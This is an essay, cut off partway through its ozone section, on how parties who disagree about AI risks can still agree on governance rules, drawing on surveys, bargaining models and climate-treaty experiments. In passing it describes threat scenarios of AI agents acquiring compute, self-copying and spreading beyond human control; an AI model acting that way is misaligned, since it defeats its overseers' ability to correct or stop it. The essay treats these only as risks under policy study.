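# Negotiating AI rules when the parties disagree about the risks

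## What do the parties disagree about?

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, treaties, standards and voluntary promises that people use to try to steer how AI is built and used. Much of it is negotiated between parties who disagree about what AI endangers, how likely the harm is and who causes it. These parties fall roughly into four groups. AI companies build the models, and a few of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models of the day, known as frontier models. Governments regulate AI, buy it and compete with one another over it. Critics, who include academics, campaigners, journalists and some of the companies' own staff, object to how the companies develop AI, or to their developing it at all. Affected groups, such as workers, artists, children and people under surveillance, live with the effects of AI without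 building or regulating it. The groups overlap, as when an engineer at an AI company signs a public appeal to slow the industry down.

A party's *threat model* is its account of what could go wrong, how, through whose actions, how likely that is and how bad it would be. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who pictures losing his job to self-driving trucks that run on the interstate day and night. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, pictures AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. Both men could be right, but a rule that contained such agents would not protect Theusch's job.

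The parties have a *shared diagnosis* when their beliefs about the dangers are close enough that they rank them and judge remedies in similar ways, even if they don't agree on a numerical estimate of the risk. Without a shared diagnosis, they may still reach a *procedural agreement*, which commits them to steps such as reporting, testing, publishing or meeting, and leaves open which risks are real or most serious. An example is a duty to report serious incidents to a regulator. A *substantive agreement* sets limits or duties aimed at a named danger, such as a ban on releasing any model that can help an amateur make a pathogen. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because someone has to define "serious incident", and that definition determines whether discrimination by a hiring tool must be reported.

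Sarosh Nagar argues in Foreign Policy's *Governments Can’t Agree on What AI Actually Is* (2026) that interests and values matter in disputes between governments, but that most writing on the subject underrates a factual disagreement about what kind of technology AI is and how fast and how far it will change things. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a modest economic effect spread over decades. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI to transform nearly every sector in a very short time. Governments that lean towards different views will want different treaties, even if they have the same interests and values.

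### Five disagreements

Arguments about "AI risk" tend to run together five questions, and evidence can do more for some of them than for others.

The parties disagree about what counts as harm. Companies have trained models on text and images from the open internet, mostly without asking the people who made them. An illustrator may call this theft, while a company may see it as closer to reading. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and found that only one in four thought companies should be free to train on anything publicly available. Among those in academic jobs, 47% said companies should need the creator's explicit permission, as did 43% of those in industry. The two sides could agree on every fact about what a company copied and still disagree about whether it wronged anyone, because their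 values differ and they also have money at stake.

The likelihood of a harm, by contrast, is a question of fact. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) write in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the root difference between those who fear catastrophe and those who do not is arguably how likely they think AI agents are to escape human control. The decisive evidence would be the catastrophe itself, so forecasters look for earlier signs on which the parties' views imply different predictions. In a 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), one quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it a 30% chance. Mathematicians can check whether a proof holds, so forecasts of this kind can show who is more accurate about the pace of AI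 progress, but not whether people will lose control of AI.

The cause of a harm is only partly a matter of fact. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. They classified a harm under "weapons and cyberattacks" if a human has to use the AI as a weapon, and under "dangerous capabilities" if misuse, the AI's own misaligned goals or an accident could each cause it. They concede that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The choice of category matters because the first suggests policing customers and the second suggests keeping the capability out of the model. Investigators can establish what a model contributed to an attack, but not which step leading to it counts as *the* cause, because that depends partly on which step people think it is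 fair to prevent.

The parties also disagree about who should prevent the harm. Say a criminal clones a voice with an AI tool and talks a pensioner out of her savings. The developer, the bank and the police could each have done something. Saeri and colleagues divide responsibility into capability (who can act), obligation (who should) and causal influence (whose failure to act lets the harm through). Evidence can inform judgements about capability and causal influence, but obligation is a moral and legal judgement. Opinion on obligation may still be less divided than one would expect. Two thirds of the researchers whom O’Donovan and colleagues surveyed agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for those systems' effects.

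Disagreement about who should bear the burden of prevention is mostly a conflict of interests, and it would remain even if the parties agreed on everything else. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. One that did so would give up its own lead for everybody's safety. Axios reported the US Treasury's answer to talk of a slowdown as "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Talks or inspections could test the claim that China won't pause, but the rest of the answer concerns who can slow down first without losing too much.

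The mix of disagreements depends on who is taking part. In a United Nations consultation, governments ranked the priorities differently from other participants. The people who drafted the European Union's code of practice for AI companies split into factions that feared different things.

### How far apart the experts are

Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 who answered that version of the question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).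 A mean three times the median suggests that a minority gave very high estimates, and Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

These answers are three years old, and AI has advanced a lot since. Katja Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but the results had not yet come out when she wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, and Kauk was still using the 2023 figures as the benchmark in November 2026. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey's questions are one-sided. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that it treats researchers as forecasters and gives them no other way to frame a concern.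 Grace replies that people underrate the survey because they misunderstand its method.

O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked their respondents, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use came first, with 10.6% of the answers, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk got 3.4%, and alignment and control another 4.0%. The team presents these results as a corrective to the talk of extinction, and they do correct the impression that AI researchers talk of little else. But they don't contradict the 5% median, because a person can think extinction has a one-in-twenty chance and still worry more about fraud. Only about 5% of those invited to the survey completed it.

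Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study in late 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is a far lower bar than extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People with quite different threat models can favour that remedy.

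### Beliefs that suit the believer

A party may also state a belief because doing so serves its interests. Bristow and colleagues list what a technology company gains from talk of extinction: it advertises the product's power, attracts investors and recruits, gets executives a hearing with regulators, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler history, in which ChatGPT brought the interest and investment, and worry about extinction followed. The same suspicion can apply to opponents of restraint, since a government that wants to win an AI race has reason to believe that its rival will never stop racing.

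One test of whether a stated belief is sincere is whether the speaker gives something up for it. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reported his complaint that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes". Giving up such a job is good evidence that someone is sincere, but it is no evidence that the belief is true. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* required less sacrifice, because the signatories asked for a way to slow everyone down together and did not ask their own employers to stop.

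Another test compares what people say to different audiences. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a thread in which Coxon wrote that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. A marketing stunt would produce the opposite pattern, but the claim rests on the word of one former employee. One can also check whether a party accepts the rules that its stated beliefs imply. If a company warns of disaster but lobbies against every binding safeguard, others have reason to doubt that it believes its own warnings.

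None of these tests catches the more common case, in which a speaker's interests shape a belief they sincerely hold. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to tell O'Donovan and colleagues that the public worries too much about AI, and almost none of them named the environment as their main worry, compared with 2% of those in universities. In interviews with 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than staff at the frontier companies. This is probably both because the company staff know more and because people who already expected such progress chose to work there.

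### Present harms and catastrophe

The best-known dispute in the field involves all five questions. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but some researchers replied angrily that it focused on speculation and ignored harms the industry was already causing. That June, a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. Critics still object to such talk. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that offering people a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking them to ignore data centres and war machines while executives get rich.

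Those who fear catastrophe answer that AI capabilities are growing unpredictably and that nobody knows how to ensure a powerful system's goals fit human ones. They think working only on today's harms is futile because it would not prevent a catastrophe.

Bristow and colleagues call this division a caricature. In it, the "Ethics" camp cares about bias and inequality and thinks the problem is social, while the "Alignment" camp cares about extinction and thinks it is technical. They argue that people's views on open-source models, the power of the companies, and whether anyone can steer technology at all combine in ways that fit neither stereotype. Both camps also distrust the companies and support many of the same regulations. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further and argues that the field should draw no sharp line between catastrophic and other harms.

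Some evidence supports them. Experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues gave five risks a better than 10% chance of catastrophe even after pragmatic precautions. Two of these, environmental harm and inequality and unemployment, are supposed to be "Ethics" topics. The American public also seems to care about both kinds of risk. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders report, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

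Even without the caricature, the parties disagree about how likely the risks are and also about values, which no experiment will settle. Bristow and colleagues find that one research tradition tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the other puts first those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

An experiment can, however, test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance. They randomly assigned participants to read five news items about existential risks, five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation,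 five about AI's benefits, or none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines modestly raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 of a point on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall correspondingly. Ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 in the first study and by a statistically unreliable 0.12 in the third. In the second study, the perceived impact of immediate harms dropped by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction for the number of hypotheses, but the third study, which was larger, found no such drop. Participants rated immediate harms as likelier than existential ones whatever they had read.

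This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction claim, that frightening headlines about future risks make readers less concerned about present ones. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because participants rated each risk separately, while a regulator with a small staff regularly has to take time from one risk to work on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same reservation and leaves open whether talk of extinction shifts funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

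Some negotiators have lost patience with the dispute. Tewari and Hickok (2026), in *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, describe a February 2026 meeting at which many participants, particularly those from the Global South or working with victims of online harm, said that safety is first of all about harms that are already happening. One participant spoke of a "tyranny of small differences" among people who agree on transparency and preventing harm but cannot agree on which harms come first. The proposal was to stop waiting for conceptual consensus and start working together on the harms that communities suffer now. But that proposal settles the order of priorities that the parties were supposed to leave open. It is still unclear whether parties with different threat models can agree on procedure first, and what, if anything, would lead them to a shared diagnosis.

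## How can people who disagree about a danger agree on a rule?

People can agree on a rule while disagreeing about why it is right, and courts and parliaments would get little done if they couldn't. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls these *incompletely theorized agreements* in his 1995 paper of that name. The parties agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it, but not on any fundamental principle. When they can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

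### Agreement without a shared reason

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) gives the protection of endangered species as one example of a rule that people can support for different reasons. One supporter believes that people have duties to nature, another that rare species keep ecosystems stable, and a third that an obscure plant may contain a medicine. They can vote for the same law without settling who is right. Likewise, people can agree that a 60 mph speed limit makes sense, and that it applies to a particular driver, without having much of a theory of punishment.

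Sunstein also quotes the judge Stephen Breyer on the US Sentencing Commission, which relied on past practice instead of deciding from principle what each crime deserved. Breyer said the commission had no alternative because there were good arguments on opposing sides. He suggested that anyone who doubted this rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve, then compare the list with their friends' lists. People who try to rank the dangers of AI face much the same difficulty.

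Judges need agreements of this kind because they have many cases to decide, little time, and colleagues they must keep working with. These agreements also let people avoid attacking one another's deepest commitments when the case doesn't require it. Negotiators of AI rules are in a similar position, except that a company or a government can leave the talks, while a judge has to rule for somebody.

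*The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, by the philosopher John Rawls (1987), describes a consensus in which people with opposing religious and moral doctrines affirm the same principles of justice for their society's basic institutions, each for moral reasons of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives the example of the Second Vatican Council, which declared a right to religious freedom on the Catholic ground of human dignity. A Muslim or an atheist could support the same right for different reasons.

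Rawls seeks agreement on abstract principles among people who may still disagree about particular cases, while Sunstein is more interested in people who agree on a case but would disagree about the principles. Rawls also cares about why an agreement lasts. He calls it a *modus vivendi* if it lasts only because neither side can gain by breaking it, as may be true of a treaty between two hostile states. His example is religious toleration in the sixteenth century, when Catholics and Protestants both thought that a ruler should repress heresy. Each side would tolerate the other only until it was strong enough to stop. In an overlapping consensus, people go on supporting the principles even if their own group becomes dominant.

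An incompletely theorized agreement may or may not survive a change in the parties' relative power. Suppose an AI company accepts a limit on training while it trails a competitor. If it would drop the limit once it took the lead, the agreement is a modus vivendi, and the other parties should prepare for that change with inspections and penalties.

Rawls also thought an agreement on principles worthless unless people agree on how to conduct inquiries and assess evidence, since otherwise they cannot tell whether an institution satisfies the principles. He proposed relying on common sense and uncontroversial scientific findings. That may be enough for a chemical with a known toxic dose, but not for *loss of control*, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, because the parties disagree about the science too.

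### An application to AI policy

In 2021 the AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed incompletely theorized agreements between people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term dangers. They thought both groups would have more influence if they acted together, and feared that public quarrels would lead policymakers to treat them as rival interest groups. The two groups had such a quarrel two years later, over the pause letter.

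Stix and Maas set two conditions. The theoretical disagreement should look intractable, either because nothing is likely to settle it soon or because nobody has time to argue it through. Both sides should also want to solve an urgent practical problem.

Stix and Maas give the example of publishing AI research that others could misuse. Some people want researchers to take more care because criminals could use the results against vulnerable people, while others fear the consequences of openly developing far more advanced systems. Both camps could support the same publishing norms. They could also agree to limit tools that steer people's behaviour without their knowledge. One camp objects to such tools as surveillance, and the other fears that a future regime could use them to make its values permanent. Stix and Maas also expected both camps to support measures against disinformation and rules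 for military AI.

Stix and Maas concede that agreeing on a rule while disagreeing about the danger carries risks. The parties may not know where their agreement ends, so a new development can split them without warning. An early deal on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a better one. Calling a dispute intractable and a problem urgent is also a position that other people may reject. The worst outcome, in their view, is an agreement on something vague, such as that developers should ensure responsible development, because the parties then stop discussing their differences and get no policy in return. They therefore recommend agreeing on concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

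The proposal was meant for potential allies. Both camps wanted stricter AI policy, and neither stood to lose much money from it. A company negotiating with its regulator, or with the illustrators whose work it used for training, has opposing interests as well as different beliefs, and good drafting does not reconcile those interests.

### When the disagreement comes back

Negotiators often agree on vague texts because they can't agree on anything else. Sunstein describes how legislators create regulatory agencies by agreeing that regulation must be "feasible" or "reasonable", or must provide "a margin of safety". They leave it to people who were not parties to the agreement to work out what this means. He saw the same thing in the new constitutions of Eastern Europe, where people adopted abstract provisions and then disputed what those provisions required.

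Suppose a company, a government and a civil rights group all sign a text that requires developers to "test for serious risks before release". The company means biological weapons, which it already tests for. The government means attacks on its power grid, and the civil rights group means software that rejects job applicants because of their race. All three can announce a success. But a year later somebody has to write the list of tests, and the same dispute resumes in a working group. The advantage has shifted to the company, which can send twenty engineers while the civil rights group can send one volunteer.

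Parties can sometimes have good reason to sign a vague rule even if they read it differently. By the time the rule is applied, they may know more, and may find they agree about most of the actual cases. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers agreements on abstractions crucial to making a constitution, and agreements on particular practices crucial to living under one. But a constitution usually comes with courts that can settle what its words mean. If an AI agreement has no court or regulator behind it, each signatory can keep reading a vague clause in its own way.

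Precise wording makes it harder for parties to agree to the same rule while interpreting it differently. For example, a duty to report any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) within three days leaves little to interpret. But the parties have to agree that this kind of theft matters, and some may not. Before signing, negotiators can estimate how much disagreement remains by asking each party separately how the text would apply to a few invented cases.

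### When is a rule worth accepting?

Agreement for different reasons has a simple counterpart in bargaining. Let *p* be the probability that a party assigns to a harm, *L* the loss if the harm happens, *r* the share of the risk that a rule would remove, and *c* the rule's cost to that party. A party that cares only about expected gains and losses will accept the rule if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*.

Two parties who fear different dangers can both expect to gain from the same rule. Suppose a duty to report incidents costs each of two groups 5 and removes 30% of the risk that each group cares about. One group sees a 50% chance of a wave of fraud, with a loss of 40, so it expects a benefit of 6. The other sees a 2% chance of a disaster, with a loss of 1,000, so it also expects a benefit of 6. The benefit exceeds the cost for both groups, so each can support the rule without believing the other's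 account of the danger.

Agreement is harder when the parties disagree about the one danger that the rule addresses. Suppose a disaster would cost each side 1,000, and a rule would halve its probability but cost each side 5. A state that puts the probability at 10% without the rule expects a benefit of 50 and a net gain of 45, so it wants the rule. A company that puts the probability at 0.2% expects a benefit of 1 and a net loss of 4, so it doesn't want the rule.

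The company would start to gain once it put the probability above 1%, since half of 1% of 1,000 is 5. So the parties can agree on the rule as long as their estimates are on the same side of 1%, even if the estimates differ. If new evidence moved the company from 0.2% to 2%, it would still think the state was exaggerating fivefold, but it would accept the rule.

A low-cost procedure makes agreement easier only if its cost is low relative to the risk it removes. A reporting duty that costs a tenth as much as the original rule, but also removes only a tenth as much of the risk, has the same 1% threshold.

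A party may also refuse a rule even if it agrees with the other side about the danger. Suppose the company accepts the state's estimate of 10% but would go bankrupt after losing 80, however much everyone else lost. It then expects a benefit of 4 from a rule that costs it 5. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish this company from one that sincerely doubts the danger, but more research on the danger would not change its decision.

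A side payment can make the rule acceptable to both sides. If the state gives the company 10, perhaps as a tax credit or a public contract, the company's net gain is 6 and the state's is 35. Any payment between 4 and 45 leaves both better off by their own estimates. But the state can't observe what the company believes or what the rule costs it, so the company has a reason to exaggerate both its doubts and its costs. Taxpayers may also object to paying a company to stop endangering them.

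### A rule that waits for a warning sign

The parties could instead agree on a rule that applies only after a stated warning sign, such as a model showing in a test that it can copy itself onto other computers. Some AI companies have used such rules, called *conditional commitments* or if-then commitments, in their own safety policies. Suppose the sign would appear in time in 90% of the cases that would otherwise end in the disaster. The company estimates a 1% chance of seeing the sign, and the state estimates a 30% chance.

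The company's expected benefit falls slightly, from 1 to 0.9, but its expected cost falls from 5 to 0.05 because it thinks it will almost certainly never have to follow the rule. Its net gain is 0.85, compared with a loss of 4 under the unconditional rule. The state gives up only 1.5 to get the company's signature and still expects a net gain of 43.5, from a benefit of 45 and a cost of 1.5.

The deal works because the sign would change the company's mind. The company puts the chance that the sign appears at 1%, and the chance that it appears and the disaster would follow at 0.18%. Seeing the sign would therefore raise the company's estimate of the disaster from 0.2% to 18%. The state's estimate would rise from 10% to 30%. They would still disagree, but both estimates would be far above the 1% at which the rule becomes worthwhile.

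This assumes that both sides trust whoever decides whether the sign has appeared. If the state runs the test, the company may suspect it of finding the sign too readily. If the company puts the chance of an announcement at 20%, it expects to lose 0.1 and will refuse. If it thinks the state will announce the sign whatever happens, the rule is in effect unconditional and the company expects to lose 4. If the company runs the test, the state may suspect it of concealing bad results. If the state expects the company to report only one sign in ten, the state's gain falls from 43.5 to 4.35. That is still a gain, but the state would be foolish to give up a binding law for it.

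If the warning sign is vague, the deal can fail even if nobody cheats. Suppose the text uses the phrase "evidence of dangerous autonomy". The company may accept the deal because it expects a narrow reading, and the state because it expects a broad one. When a model does something odd, they discover that they agreed to different rules. Vague wording can therefore help the parties reach a deal that is harder to keep. The sign also has to come early enough for the rule to reduce the risk. If it came so late that the rule could remove only 10% of the risk instead of half, the state's gain would fall to 7.5.

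Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses a similar problem in deals that people might make before AI transforms the economy. The deals pay out according to the answer to an open question, so the parties must agree beforehand on what would settle the question and who would judge. The judge could be a wise mutual friend, or an AI model from a developer whom both sides roughly trust. Forethought concedes that the parties would also have to negotiate which model to use and how to word the question.

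### Trading across priorities

Parties who rank the dangers differently can also trade, so that each gets the rule it cares about most. For example, a group that fears catastrophe might want limits on frontier models, while a labor union wants employers to give notice before they automate jobs. If each values its own rule at 20 and expects to lose 5 from the other's, neither would accept the other's rule alone, but each gains 15 from the pair. They don't have to settle which danger is worse, and the trade works because their priorities differ. Forethought points out that legislators routinely vote for one another's bills on this basis.

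The essay gives a numerical example of how much each side can gain from a trade. Ava and Ben each have 50 units of resources in each of two possible futures. One future has a 10% chance, and Ava believes a unit could do a hundred times as much good there as in the other. Ben values a unit equally in both. Ben trades all his units in the unlikely future for 6 of Ava's in the likely one. By their own estimates, Ava's expected value rises from 545 to about 1,040 and Ben's from 50 to 50.4.

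Ava has only doubled her resources in the future she cares about, even though she values them a hundred times as highly there, because Ben has no more to sell. In a larger market she could buy from many people, but her own resources would limit her. What a party can get from trading depends on what it and the others own, however strongly it feels. An AI company can offer money, access to its models or a delayed release. A group of illustrators has much less to offer, so trading may leave them with little even if everyone else gains.

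A trade can fail if the regulator can't afford to enforce both rules. Suppose the limits on frontier models and the notice rule each need 60 inspectors, and the regulator has only 100. If it enforces the limits first, only 40 inspectors remain for the notice rule. A union that expects employers to ignore the notice rule as a result gains nothing from it and still loses 5 from the limits, so it rejects the package. The parties then have to argue about which danger should come first, which the trade was supposed to avoid. Funding each rule separately or finding one rule that serves both sides would help, but someone has to pay for that.

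### What the threshold experiments found

In the examples so far, one or two parties decide whether a rule is worth its drawbacks. Many dangers require more parties to act, and each would prefer the others to bear the burden. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how uncertainty affects cooperation in that situation. They had climate change in mind but did not tell the participants.

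Researchers recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on chips, and another €20 that they could not spend but could lose. The first ten chips a player bought cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each of the ten players €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, which were not binding.

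Ten groups played under each of four conditions. In one, players knew both the threshold and the loss. In another, they knew only that the loss lay between €10 and €20. In a third, they knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips. In the fourth, they knew only the ranges for both. A spinning wheel picked the unknown numbers after the players had contributed.

| What the players did not know | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
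|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Location of the threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the disaster did not harm cooperation, which collapsed only when groups were unsure where the threshold lay. Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and all of them lost. Two groups failed despite knowing both the threshold and the size of the disaster, and in each, a single player had contributed far less than promised.

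Pledges also became less reliable. When players knew the threshold, 98% of them contributed at least as much as they had pledged, but when they did not know it, roughly four in five contributed less. They proposed higher targets than the other groups and then contributed about half as much. In a questionnaire afterwards, players said they made their proposals to motivate the others.

The prices in the game explain most of this. With a threshold of 150, a player's fair share is 15 chips, which cost €6 in total. If everyone else pays a fair share, a player who contributes nothing saves €6 and loses €15. Even when the size of the loss is unknown, it is at least €10, so a player still loses more than they save by contributing nothing. The players only need to coordinate. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when avoiding a catastrophe is worth enough to the parties,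 the threat of it effectively enforces their agreement.

Now suppose that the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Once the group has passed 100, each further chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it. The chip earns that player another €0.05 but costs €1. Each player therefore does better by holding back, even though the chip is worth €2 to the ten players together and they would all be better off if everyone bought more. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of why selfish parties fail to cooperate.

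The same calculation shows how narrow the range must be before players have a reason to pay. If the threshold lies within a range of 20 chips, each further chip lowers the risk by five percentage points and is worth €0.80, still less than it costs. Within a range of ten chips, each is worth €1.55, enough to justify buying it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether behaviour changes at such a dividing line. No group avoided catastrophe when the range was 100, 30 or 20 chips wide. With a range of ten chips, 40% of groups did, compared with 80% when they knew the threshold exactly.

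*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a further experiment, which tested whether a warning midway through the game could restore cooperation. The 240 participants played ten rounds in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and stood to lose 90% of whatever remained if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of them unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, or between $108 and $132.

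Thirty percent of the groups without a warning contributed enough to meet a threshold of $120, compared with 40% of those with the wide warning, 70% of those with the narrow one, and 90% of those that had known the threshold from the start. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30% and 70% is not statistically reliable, although the narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Even with the narrow warning, most groups only reduced their risk, and just two of the ten reached the $132 ($22 a player) that would have made them safe.

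### Disagreement is not shared uncertainty

Something similar may be true of AI. Suppose that people could lose control of a model beyond some level of capability, and that nobody knows what that level is. If the experiments are any guide, developers could all agree that crossing it would be terrible and still race towards it. Finding out where the danger begins would help more than better estimates of the harm, but a rough estimate of that level might not be enough.

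Negotiators could choose a line themselves, but it would lack the deterrent that worked in the laboratory, because crossing it might have no consequences. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that this is why climate negotiators wanted science to set their threshold. They recommend changing the incentives in other ways, such as restricting trade with countries that stay outside a treaty, so that countries benefit from joining wherever the threshold lies. The game also differs from AI development because its players succeed or fail by their combined effort, while a single AI company might cross a dangerous threshold however careful the others were.

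The larger difference is that the players in Magdeburg did not disagree. They had the same information about the range of possible thresholds, and they watched the same wheel pick one. In other experiments, the players don't know the odds at all, but they don't disagree either, because they all lack the same information. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that in some of these experiments, groups do worse than groups that know the odds, while other studies find no significant effect.

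Suppose some of the ten players had been certain there was no threshold. A chip would have earned a sceptic €0.05 but cost at least €0.10, so a selfish sceptic would have bought none. With two sceptics, the other eight could still have reached 150 chips at a cost of about €10 each, which would have been worth paying to avoid losing €15. With three, the remaining seven could not have reached 150 even by buying every chip available to them. A group can therefore reach its target despite a few sceptics, but only if the others are willing and able to pay more.

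Disagreement can also prevent a deal that shared uncertainty would make possible. Forethought imagines the United States and China competing for a decisive advantage that would give the winner 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. If each side thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, it would prefer any guaranteed share above 100 units to racing. That leaves 9,800 units to bargain over. If both agree that one side has a 99% chance of winning, less than a tenth of the total is left to bargain over, though some deal is still possible.

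The essay assumes that the two sides agree on the odds. If each is instead 95% sure it will win, the same formula gives each a minimum demand of more than 6,300 units out of 10,000, so no division can satisfy both. Even if they had the same information about everything except who is ahead, they could fail to reach a deal that would have been easy if they had been equally unsure.

Unlike shared uncertainty, disagreement lets the parties bet. Suppose the state pays the company from the earlier example 5 now, and the company promises to pay the state 50 if the warning sign appears. The company gives the sign a 1% chance, so it expects to pay 0.5 and gain 4.5 overall. The state gives it a 30% chance, so it expects to receive 15 and gain 10 overall. Such a bet could help pay for precautions the company would otherwise refuse, provided the company could still pay if it lost. The bet would also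 show whether the company believed its own estimate.

But a bet, like a conditional rule, needs a result that both sides will accept. The players Hurlstone and colleagues warned mid-game had no reason to doubt the experimenters. A warning about AI would come from a company, a government or a group of scientists, and a party that disagrees about the danger may well distrust whoever issues it.

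## Have other fields agreed on procedure before they agreed on the danger?

Governments have signed treaties on ozone depletion, acid rain in Europe and climate change even though some of them doubted the dangers. They used the same method each time. States first sign a *framework convention*, a mainly procedural agreement in which they accept a general aim and agree to monitor the problem, share research and keep meeting. They negotiate substantive limits later, in separate treaties called protocols, which each state can join or refuse.

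| | Ozone | Acid rain in Europe | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In dispute at the start | Whether industrial gases called CFCs were destroying ozone | Whether pollution from abroad did serious harm | How much warming to expect and how bad it would be |
| Framework | Vienna, 1985 | Geneva, 1979 | Rio de Janeiro, 1992 |
| First limits | Montreal, 1987 | Helsinki, 1985 | Kyoto, 1997 |
| What narrowed the dispute | Measurements of ozone loss | Shared monitoring and damage to German forests | Decades of research and joint assessments |
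| The harm since then | The ozone layer is recovering | European sulphur emissions have fallen by at least 80% from their peak | Emissions are well above their 1992 level |

### Ozone: limits before proof

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators and hairspray, rise to the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. *Vienna Convention at 40*, a history from the UN Environment Programme, recounts that governments adopted a research plan in 1976. Estimates of the likely ozone loss then varied widely from year to year, and some people used the changes to cast doubt on the whole hypothesis.

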